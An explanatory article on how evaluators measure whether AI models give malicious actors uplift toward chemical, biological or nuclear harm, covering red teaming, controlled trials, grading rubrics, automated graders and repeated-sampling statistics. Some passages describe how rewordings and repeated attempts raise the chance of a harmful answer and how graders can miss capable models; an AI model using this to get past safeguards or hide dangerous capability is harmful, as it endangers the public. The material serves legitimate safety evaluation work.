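# Measuring how much AI assistance adds to a malicious actor's ability to cause catastrophic harm

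## What uplift means and why a dangerous answer is not enough to show it

In AI safety, uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Much of the discussion concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text, including a good deal of science, and their developers worry that a model could help someone cause mass harm who would otherwise have failed. Since about 2023, companies, governments and academic groups have tried to measure how much models help. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

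*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is an early public account of such testing. It describes a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing one of the company's models for harmful capabilities, a practice called red teaming. The experts used a private interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, so their results show what the model could produce, and an ordinary customer might have received less. They found that models of the time could "sometimes" give expert-level knowledge that was sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed. This happened rarely in most of the areas they studied and often in the others.

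That finding combines the quality of the information with how often the model provides it, which evaluators now measure separately. Graders usually judge quality with a rubric, a written list of criteria and points. Measuring frequency requires repeated attempts. Anthropic published no figures for either because it considered the details highly sensitive, so readers cannot tell whether "sometimes" meant one answer in three or one in three hundred.

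The difference matters because, as the company pointed out, causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so a single harmful-sounding output may be useless alone. Before testing began, the experts therefore wrote threat models describing which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be.

Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor who already had internet access in two ways, by speeding up work the person would have managed anyway and by enabling tasks that had been out of reach. Speedup is measured in hours saved and matters most for people who already have skills. Enabling new tasks widens the pool of people who might try, and is measured by how many succeed at all. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* has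 since described this second effect, with AI systems helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that they could not previously have done.

In 2023 the company judged both effects to be probably small and growing fairly fast. It worried that, without mitigation, the risk could become real within two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The forecast is hard to score because it applied only if nobody acted, and developers did. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an announcement distributed by the Australian news agency AAP, several companies released models in 2025 with heightened safeguards after their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons, which is a much weaker result than finding such help.

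### A comparison between people

The experts could not have measured uplift by spending more hours with the model, because they saw what it produced but not what a person with bad intentions would have found without it. Anthropic itself said that a very important experiment still to run was measuring the speedup from a language model compared with, for example, a search engine.

Uplift is the difference in performance between a person with the model and a similar person without it. Ideally, the same person would attempt the same task both ways, but the first attempt would affect the second. Researchers instead randomly assign similar people to work with or without the model, a design called a randomized controlled trial. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines such studies as measuring how far access to an AI system, or use of it, changes human performance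 on a task relative to a control group. The baseline is what the control group may use, usually the internet without AI models.

An expert-level answer may provide no uplift if a web search would have turned up the same information. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, ran some early tests before the international AI summit of November 2023. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that in many instances web search and language models gave users broadly the same level of information, though the models were sometimes faster. Where the models seemed to have an advantage, it was in coaching and troubleshooting, but they were also frequently wrong, and AISI thought they might even make a novice less capable. An answer that looks harmless, such as patient help with an ordinary laboratory mistake, may still provide uplift if it is what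 a struggling novice lacked.

Much early work left out the comparison with what people can do without the model. In one AISI project, security experts broke a cyberattack into tasks and scored language models against expert performance on each, but AISI acknowledged that nobody had compared the result with what people could do unaided. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which proposes judging AI models by the risk they add to what already exists, criticizes a 2023 biosecurity paper by Gopal and colleagues for not comparing the model with information already on the internet. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues say the omission is still common in red teaming and recommend testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the users contributed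 anything or just passed its output along.

Organisations disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. AISI ties the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it much as AISI does, with a focus on CBRN risks, but does not define a method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. The paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access to a model may change nothing or make people perform worse. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer for the same reason.

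Part of this disagreement is about terms. RAND and AISI are asking the same question about different people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, which means the same thing as uplift. Using "uplift" for progress between model versions is more misleading, because a new model can score far above its predecessor while the people who use it do no better than before.

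### Knowledge, willingness, achievement and risk

Public discussion tends to conflate four things: the knowledge a model contains, the requests it will answer, what a user achieves with it, and the resulting risk to the world. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the next.

A model's knowledge and its willingness to answer are the easiest factors to separate. In tests from May 2024, AISI (2024) graded separately whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed the task. An evaluator who records only refusals misses correctness and task completion. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) audited 32 models and found that most refused almost nothing, yet their scores on a measure of predicted functional risk ranged from 0% to 50.7%. A proxy for biological capability tracked those scores closely, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 is a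 perfect match). So a model that answers everything may be harmless because it knows little, and a later version can become dangerous without any change in how often it refuses. The audit predicted risk and involved no users, so its result can inform how to rank models but doesn't show what anyone could do with them.

Conversely, a test can underestimate a model that refuses dangerous requests but could answer them. The refusals may protect the public, but a tester who stops at the first one won't find out what the model can do, and a developer can change a model's refusals without removing anything it has learned. The experts in 2023 therefore worked without some of the usual safeguards. Results from such a test overstate what a customer could get from the public version, unless the customer finds a way around the safeguards.

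A user may not be able to turn a model's knowledge into a working result. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that within a year the company's models went from scoring below world-class virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. It also describes a small controlled study in which novices with the newest model did somewhat better at a planning task than novices without it, but even the highest-scoring plan from a participant with the model contained critical mistakes that would have led to failure in the real world.

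How much a model's knowledge helps users also depends on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices improved greatly on computer-based biology tasks, often reaching expert level. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate a model's effect on laboratory work, partly because novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so novices' lack of manual skill does not explain the whole gap between knowledge and achievement. Newer models do better, so measurements of this gap go out of date.

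The step from achievement to risk brings in the rest of the world. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as a product:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The risk that AI adds is the product of the three with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all routes. A study of uplift bears mainly on P, and only on part of it, because participants usually work on a safe stand-in for one stage of the task, while P covers the whole attempt. N and h can change independently of P. Tripling a small P adds little expected harm if almost nobody tries, and harm can grow with P unchanged if easy help tempts many more people to try. When Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to biology, they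 concluded that the available evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate.

N and P depend partly on factors that have little to do with any model. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out that a competent plan may not be enough to carry out an attack, because an attacker would also need sophisticated equipment, time, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds intent, treating a model's capabilities as neutral and risky only through what a person means to do and does. It therefore argues that researchers should first describe the risk explicitly and then derive from it what will count as uplift. For an attacker with few resources, they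 might measure whether a procedure can be made to work with poor supplies, but that outcome would tell them very little about a well-equipped attacker.

### Stating the size of an effect

Suppose that researchers have settled on a task and counted who succeeds. Write p₀ for the success rate without the model and p₁ for the rate with it. There are two standard ways to state the uplift. The difference in success rates is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀. ("Risk" is a borrowing from medicine and here means only the probability of the outcome.)

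The risk ratio and the risk difference can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. In one invented trial, the model raises the success rate from 2% to 6%. The ratio is 3, and the difference is 4 percentage points, or 40 extra successes per 1,000 people. In a second invented trial, the rate rises from 40% to 60%. The ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 points, or 200 extra successes per 1,000. Reporting only that success tripled in the first trial would make the smaller absolute change sound like the bigger one. The difference equals p₀ × (ratio − 1), where p₀ is the baseline success rate without the model, so a ratio means little to a reader who does not know p₀.

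Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the primary measure because it is easy to read and has no units, which they think lets people compare different tasks and studies. They suggest that studies should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. But success rates stop at 100%, so a ratio of 5 is impossible once the baseline exceeds 20%. Neither of the invented trials would reach that ratio, even the one with 200 extra successes per 1,000. They also use the ratio to compare scores, which requires even more care because a plan that earns twice the points is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

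The ratio, unlike the difference in success rates, has no finite value when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because its denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the task is truly impossible without AI, but it is risky in a small study, because zero successes among 30 people is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

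Because a study includes only a sample of people, it should report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that remain plausible given the data at a stated level such as 95%. If the interval for a risk ratio runs from 0.8 to 3, the data are compatible with both a slight loss and a tripling, so the study does not establish either.

Developers have often left open how much uplift is enough to act on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework that sets its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, at "material uplift". The framework explains that controlled trials can measure uplift by comparing people with and without the model, but it does not define how much uplift is material.

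### Why most public work concerns biology

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them. Six were about biology, more than any other subject. The sample includes only studies whose researchers were willing to talk, so it is not a complete count, but its focus on biology fits the priorities that governments and companies have announced.

One reason is the scale of the possible harm. Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators should give priority to capabilities that could lead to large-scale outbreaks, because these could spread globally and there may be little opportunity to stop them once they begin. Another reason is secrecy. Governments closely guard information about nuclear weapons, and the testing takes place under the same secrecy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had evaluated Claude for nuclear and radiological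 knowledge in a classified environment, with government staff doing the red teaming. Biology also has sensitive details, but much of its ordinary laboratory practice is open, so researchers can build harmless stand-in tasks and publish how people performed on them. Their results do not automatically apply to other CBRN weapons, where materials, equipment and skills may limit an attacker in different proportions.

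## Rating a single answer for accuracy, detail and usefulness

In 2023, Anthropic described the answers that worried it most as sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed. An answer can have any one of these qualities without the others. A fifth quality, added value over a web search, determines whether the answer could contribute to uplift at all. Evaluators score these qualities using a marking scheme, markers who know the subject, and a procedure for handling disagreements between markers.

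### Five qualities of an answer

Suppose that someone who has never repaired a bicycle asks how to fix a flat tyre.

Accuracy means that the statements in the answer are correct. If a cyclist asks how to fix a flat tire, "The inner tube has a hole and you need to close it" is accurate but doesn't explain how to do the repair. Detail, or completeness, means that the answer includes the necessary steps. A twelve-step answer with one wrong step can leave the cyclist worse off than a vague one, because it gives them instructions to follow.

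Usefulness depends on who is asking. "Patch the tube and reseat the bead" is enough for a mechanic but not for a beginner who doesn't know what a bead is. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for different user groups and levels of expertise. According to the review, people acting alone are likely to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and their own skills will still limit them. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

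Sophistication is the level of expertise that an answer reflects. An account of how rubber cement bonds to a tube at the molecular level might take a chemist to write, but it wouldn't help someone fix a flat tyre. Sophistication is worrying when the answer is also useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, includes a sample threat model about people with at most an undergraduate science degree. It treats PhD-level advice on specialised laboratory techniques as concerning if the model gives it in an accessible way.

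Good instructions for fixing a tyre are all over the internet, so even a perfect answer from a model adds little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) accordingly separates the quality of a model's instructions from how often users succeed with them and how much they add to public sources. A grader who sees only a single answer can judge its quality but not the other two.

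### A rubric for a flat tyre

Here is an invented rubric for the tyre question, with the marks two invented answers would earn. Three of the eight criteria are essential, meaning the repair fails without them.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the tools | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removes the wheel and tube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the hole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks the tyre for whatever made the hole and removes it (essential) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
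| Patches or replaces the tube (essential) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests the tube for leaks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refits the tyre and wheel (essential) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the right pressure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Answer A's repair fails, but it gets a higher total score than Answer B. Answer A is long and pleasant to read, but a cyclist who follows it mends the tube and then gets a second puncture from the piece of glass that caused the first. Answer B is terse and leaves out a few obvious details, but the tyre holds air.

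One remedy is to fail any answer that misses an essential criterion before counting points. Another is to arrange the rubric in levels, each requiring everything in the levels below it. Both require the rubric's writer to know in advance which steps are essential. Neither would catch an answer that meets all eight criteria but also recommends oiling the brakes, so a rubric also needs a way to penalise serious errors it doesn't list.

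Writers of rubrics must also decide whether to give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared three-level marks with yes-or-no marks on the same kind of criteria. With yes-or-no marks, agreement between human graders and language-model graders rose by about 20 percentage points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of that rise occurs because graders have fewer ways to disagree when they choose between two options. The improvement is still a good reason to split a vague criterion, such as "explains the repair well", into several that a grader can mark yes or no.

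### Graders and their disagreements

Graders should understand the subject but not know who produced each answer. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a project on turning imperfect laboratory protocols into instructions that people and machines can carry out, two experts with three to five years of relevant experience re-marked a sample of answers that language models had already graded. The researchers hid which model had written each answer, so that its reputation could not sway the experts, and hid the earlier scores, which might have pulled the experts' own scores toward them. Studies that compare people with and without AI also need to hide which answers were produced with AI, although the writing style may reveal it.

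Evaluators then have to measure how far the graders agree, and simple percentages can flatter them. Take two graders who each flag 10 answers out of 100 as dangerous and give the same verdict on 84. That sounds respectable, but they would agree on about 82 by chance alone, because most answers are harmless and both graders usually say so. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement expected by chance pₑ:

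κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 18 answers that at least one grader flagged, both flagged only two. Dangerous answers are often rare, so this problem can arise in real evaluations.

Some disagreement between graders comes from the question itself, so no grader, human or automated, should be expected to avoid it. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of detective cases, had five people mark sample answers independently, then judged its automated grader by whether it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

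When graders disagree, evaluators can average their scores, take the median, or have the graders discuss the answer and score it again. They can also rewrite the rubric, which is often the best choice when two competent graders have read the same line of it differently.

### RAND's automated grader

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers at RAND tried using a language model instead. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on knowledge questions and on writing step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. The grader scored each answer with a rubric the researchers had written. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, and models with better general reasoning ability tended to score higher.

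In preliminary checks the automated grader matched human experts, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They planned to cover more techniques and threat models and to address problems in the rubrics, such as clarity and the order of steps. An answer can earn every point on any checklist even if its steps are in an order that cannot work.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes the test set in more detail. The set has 48 answers, all written by Mistral-7B, a small open model. Three biologists with doctorates marked each answer against its own list of 1 to 22 criteria, and the average of their marks served as the correct score. This gives little reason to trust the grader with today's models, because it could match experts on a weak model's mistakes and still miss a subtle mistake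 in a long, polished answer from a strong one.

Dev and colleagues used the same 48 answers to compare several ways of setting up a grader. The simplest setup, GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric in a single prompt, performed best. Its marks differed from the experts' average by 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The model needed less than a thousandth of the time and money. The result supports replacing untrained graders with a model, but it doesn't show whether a model can replace the biologists. Dev and colleagues encourage benchmark developers to check automated graders against domain experts before using them.

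Evaluations still differ in whether they grade criteria one at a time or together. Dev and colleagues found that marking one criterion at a time helped some smaller grading models but gave larger ones no consistent advantage. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which has 149 tasks drawn from 96 published laboratory protocols, nevertheless presents each criterion to its grader separately so that each score reflects that criterion alone. Scores from the two grading models it tested did not differ significantly. This suggests that the choice of grader matters little, but two language models can miss the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert.

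Graders are likely to overrate well-written answers. Dev and colleagues list known biases of language-model graders, including a preference for longer answers and for the grading model's own output. A confident style can also sway human markers. Evaluators have responded with yes-or-no criteria, which leave less room for a general impression, and with spot checks by experts. In *LabCompiler*, the experts' scores were within two percentage points of the automated scores on every task. But those were overall scores, and a grader that is too generous to fluent answers and too harsh on clumsy ones can still get the average exactly right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report whether they validated an automated grader against experts and how well the two agreed, so readers can at least tell when a grader hasn't been validated.

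### Would the instructions work?

The UK's AISI uses automated graders for the harder question of whether a laboratory protocol would succeed if someone followed it. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink published the method in *Long-Form Tasks* in December 2024. The model being tested receives a broad goal and has to write complete instructions, a task that would take a human expert several hours. In some runs it can search the web or read papers selected by experts, and in some it can revise its instructions after criticism from a second copy of itself.

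The grader then works up a scale from 0 to 10 and stops at the first level whose requirements the plan does not meet. A plan below 5 lacks something fundamental and would fail unless somebody corrected it. A plan at 5 or above counts as feasible, and 10 means near-certain success. This scale would have caught the tyre repair that left the glass in. It also loses information, because one early omission can hold an otherwise excellent plan at 2. AISI therefore reports a second score, which gives each rubric item one to four points and adds them up. The grader marks every plan ten times, and AISI reports the median. The graders can come from different families of language models to avoid bias.

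The published example is a plan for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without spreading the trait through pollen. The automated grader judged 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the feasible plans and downgraded more than 70% of that sample. A common reason was that the rubric required the plan to name the exact piece of carrier DNA, and the automated grader had often accepted a generic one.

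The experts were following the rubric closely, so the difference was over how strictly to read one line of it. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether the requirement affects a plan's chance of success, and would either delete it or spell it out depending on what the experts say. Some downgraded plans may still have counted as feasible, since a drop from 8 to 6 leaves a plan feasible. But a percentage that can change this much with the reading of one requirement should not be taken as a probability of success in a laboratory.

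Pencharz and colleagues also report that, after several rounds of adjustment, automated scores correlate strongly with expert scores. The automated grader could still be too lenient, because a grader that always scores two points too high would correlate perfectly with the experts while passing plans that deserve a 3.

AISI's expert check can catch plans that the grader wrongly passed but not workable plans that it wrongly failed, because the experts see only five plans per task, chosen at random from those the grader judged feasible. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader marks down valid methods missing from the rubric. In a safety test, I expect wrongly failing a workable plan to be the more serious error, because it makes a capable model look harmless.

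The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has the latest figures, covering models released up to October 2025. AISI first saw models produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and by the time of the report they did so consistently for a range of complex tasks. Because a protocol can score well on paper and still fail in practice, AISI also tried selected protocols in a physical laboratory and reports that they were feasible. This shows that a high score can correspond to a working procedure. To learn how often it does, evaluators would need to try a random sample of protocols, including some that the grader had marked as failing.

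In the same report, non-experts who wrote a virology protocol with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this is not a risk ratio, which compares success rates. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 54% success rate for the group using the model, a risk ratio of 2.7.

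### Prompts that a web search does not answer

A feasibility score does not show whether a search engine would have done as well. The firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group accounted for this when choosing their questions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team divided the bacterial threat into categories, elements and tasks, including operational tasks that involve no biology, and wrote queries for each task. The team later turned queries into prompts and kept those that a person with traditional search tools could not easily answer.

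The final set has 1,010 prompts. Each met at least one of four criteria: the information might not be on the web, the question needed analysis beyond simple searches, finding everything might take hours, or traditional search had returned an inaccurate answer. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that a high-scoring answer to any of these prompts implies at least some uplift. That inference is fair if uplift means one information tool outperforming another, which is how they define it. But a high score does not show that a person would achieve more, and if the only obstacle was a few hours of searching, the person only gains speed.

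For the pilot, 15 experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations marked 942 answers from one unnamed open model. Each expert received between 200 and 400 answers, which works out at roughly three to six markers per answer. They rated accuracy, completeness and danger to the public from 0 to 10, novelty from 0 to 5, and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer from 0 to 100. (The paper calls the danger scale "safety", although a high score means a more dangerous answer.)

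| Rating | Average | Share at 6 or above | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.3 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.8 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger | 3.4 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | n/a | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model's answers were usually accurate but often incomplete, and Ackerman and colleagues concluded that it posed a relatively low biosecurity risk. An evaluator who had measured only accuracy would have been far more alarmed. A score of 6 on the accuracy scale describes an answer with at least one significant error, so some answers above the lower threshold could contain the kind of mistake that ruins a procedure.

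Acceptance ratings averaged 81 out of 100, so the markers scored many answers highly even though they lacked necessary steps. The paper presents these ratings as estimates of how likely a general user would be to accept an answer, but the form asked how likely the markers themselves would be to accept it. Experts can fill in a missing step without noticing, which makes it hard for them to judge what a beginner could use.

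To settle disagreements, the team took the median mark and discarded any mark more than a quarter of the scale away from it. This removes typing mistakes, but also the mark of a lone expert who spots a fatal error that the others have missed. Ackerman and colleagues reply that the rule changed the medians by less than 2%, and they suggest a more expensive alternative, a Delphi process, in which experts revise their marks over several rounds. The small change in the medians is reassuring about the overall results, but a median ignores a lone correct objection even when the mark is kept.

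They also combine the ratings into one risk score. Before adjustments for novelty, acceptance and refusals, the printed formula is:

(danger × 5) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)

Multiplying the two brackets gives a maximum score of 2,500, yet the thresholds of concern are 55 and 70 and the average score in the pilot was 33. Adding them fits much better, because the maximum becomes 100 and the pilot's average ratings produce about 34.5. The multiplication sign is probably a misprint, but anyone reusing the formula should check, because a single zero would reduce the whole score to zero only if the brackets are multiplied.

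### When models know more than their graders

Ackerman and colleagues argue that long, open-ended answers can't be marked automatically, while RAND and AISI are trying to automate the marking. Both approaches rely on experts, either to mark the answers or to write the rubric and check the automated marking. That reliance is becoming harder to defend as models outscore experts. On AISI's open-ended questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and by 2025 the best models beat the experts' biology score by up to 60%. On troubleshooting laboratory work, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

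In the Nemesys pilot, expert markers rated 90.2% of the model's answers at 6 or above for accuracy when the information was possibly not on the web at all. This was narrowly the highest share of the four groups. The experts may have known the answers from their own work, or they may have been judging whether the answers sounded right, and the ratings don't show which.

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, and a group of specialists knows more than any one member. Pencharz and colleagues would prefer rubrics that reflect the consensus of a larger group, and want human experts to attempt the tasks too, to give the scores a reference point. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute published a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of automated graders. These steps reduce the influence of a single careless or idiosyncratic marker, but do less to correct errors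 that the whole field shares. Dev and colleagues warn against treating human marks as a gold standard, and suspect that wrong reference marks and ambiguous questions already limit how much improvement their tests can detect.

AISI's wet-lab checks deserve more weight than its rubric scores, because an experiment can fail even when every marker has approved the plan. But the checks are slow, and evaluators can run them only on procedures that are safe enough to try.

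## How often a model gives expert-level information

When an expert grades a model's answer, or a laboratory test confirms it, the result applies only to that answer. Someone who relies on a model needs many answers and usually has no expert to check them, so evaluators also have to measure how often the answers are good. One expert-level answer shows that the model can produce such information, but not that the next person to ask would get an answer as good, or that the same person would get a good answer to their next question.

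### Four percentages that sound alike

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 questions about bicycle repair, 20 times each. The evaluator repeats the questions because a language model's answers are partly random, so the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

If 30 of the 50 questions usually get a good answer, for example, the model reaches expert level on 60% of topics. This figure depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picked. It also matters which areas the good answers are in. A single average over all areas would have hidden Anthropic's 2023 finding that expert-level answers were rare in most areas but frequent in others.

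The share of attempts that succeed is specific to each question. A model might correctly answer a question about a flat tyre 19 times out of 20, but a question about a hub gear only once in 20. AISI found that an automated grader rated 86% of one model's petunia plans as feasible, but that percentage is weak evidence of how the model would do on another task.

Evaluators have to study people to learn what share of users get a good answer. Users ask follow-up questions, give up early, or accept a bad answer. They also word their questions differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A rate measured on the evaluator's wording may therefore be far from the rate that users get.

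A model has two separate refusal rates, one for requests it should refuse and one for harmless requests. OpenAI reported improvement on both for GPT-6 Astra, but company-wide figures usually combine them. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards, which pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Because that percentage is a share of all sessions, it can't be used to tell how many dangerous requests got through.

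Refusals can also distort the share of successful attempts. A model that refuses 90% of requests and answers half of the rest correctly has the same 5% success rate as a model that never refuses but answers only 5% of requests correctly. The first model would become much more dangerous if its refusals stopped working, and an evaluator who reports only the success rate does not show this difference.

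### Ten answers in a row

Harm often requires many accurate pieces of information. If a task needs k answers, each is right with probability p, and errors are independent (one wrong answer makes the next neither more nor less likely to be wrong), then

P(all k right) = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of ten answers right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. So a gain that looks modest on a chart of single-answer accuracy makes a person who needs all ten answers likely to succeed instead of likely to fail.

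The formula also assumes that the user needs every answer and that any error makes the whole attempt fail. Real users can sometimes notice that an answer is wrong and ask again. If they always noticed, and the second attempt was independent of the first, a 90% chance per answer would become 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and the chance of getting all ten right would again be about 90%. In this example, spotting errors and retrying has the same effect as cutting the model's error rate tenfold. The same model may help an expert more than a beginner partly because the expert is more likely to spot errors.

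The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If a model's errors tend to occur together, its chance of getting all ten answers right is higher than 35%. In the extreme case where the answers are always either all right or all wrong, the chance is 90%.

### Twenty attempts at one answer

Repetition helps when a single success is enough. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

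P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers call this quantity pass@k, with k for the number of attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate from N recorded attempts, of which C succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

For example, if one of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimate for five attempts is 25%, because five attempts drawn at random from the 20 include the successful one a quarter of the time. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means the model can produce solutions, but not consistently. According to the same paper, pass@k neither predicts nor sets an upper limit on what the model could do after further training.

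The 64% is useful only to a user who can tell which of the 20 answers is right. A programmer can run each candidate program against tests, but a novice with 20 confidently worded and conflicting sets of laboratory instructions has no such check, and trying them all takes time and materials.

Automatic selection methods don't remove the difficulty of picking the correct answer from many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which studied repeated sampling on problems with known answers, found that majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving before 100 attempts, although further attempts kept producing correct answers. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), which used 441 hard geometry problems, doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but a trained selection method picked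 the correct answer for about 38% of problems in both cases. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that voting levels off because the vote settles on the model's most common answer as attempts increase. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more certain to choose it.

### Errors that repeat

A model that has learned something false about one step may get that step wrong every time. Twenty attempts then produce twenty wrong answers.

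Two hypothetical models could both succeed on 5% of attempts, averaged over many questions, yet differ in how much they gain from repeated attempts. If the first has a 5% chance on every question, it will have answered about 64% of them at least once after 20 attempts at each. If the second always succeeds on one question in 20 and never on the others, it will have answered only 5%, however many attempts it makes. Bay and Yearick prove that the textbook formula, applied to an average success rate, gives an upper limit on the share of questions answered at least once, and that real results fall below this limit whenever questions differ in difficulty. In the geometry study, the average attempt was right 24% of the time, so the formula would predict that 16 attempts solve nearly 99% of the problems, but they solved 69%.

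Bay and Yearick locate most of this correlation in the questions. Once they allow for how hard each question is, they find little dependence between repeated attempts at it. Repeating a question is therefore a sound way to measure the model's success rate on that question but a poor way to measure its accuracy overall. For the second purpose, n attempts are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

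independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same question. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts carry about as much information as ten. An evaluator with a fixed budget would do better to add questions.

Some agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) get almost the same results each time they attempt certain tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis with three attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra's score for at least one success equalled its score for three successes on one class of tasks, which means it solved each task on either all three attempts or none.

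Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two apparently unrelated models gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

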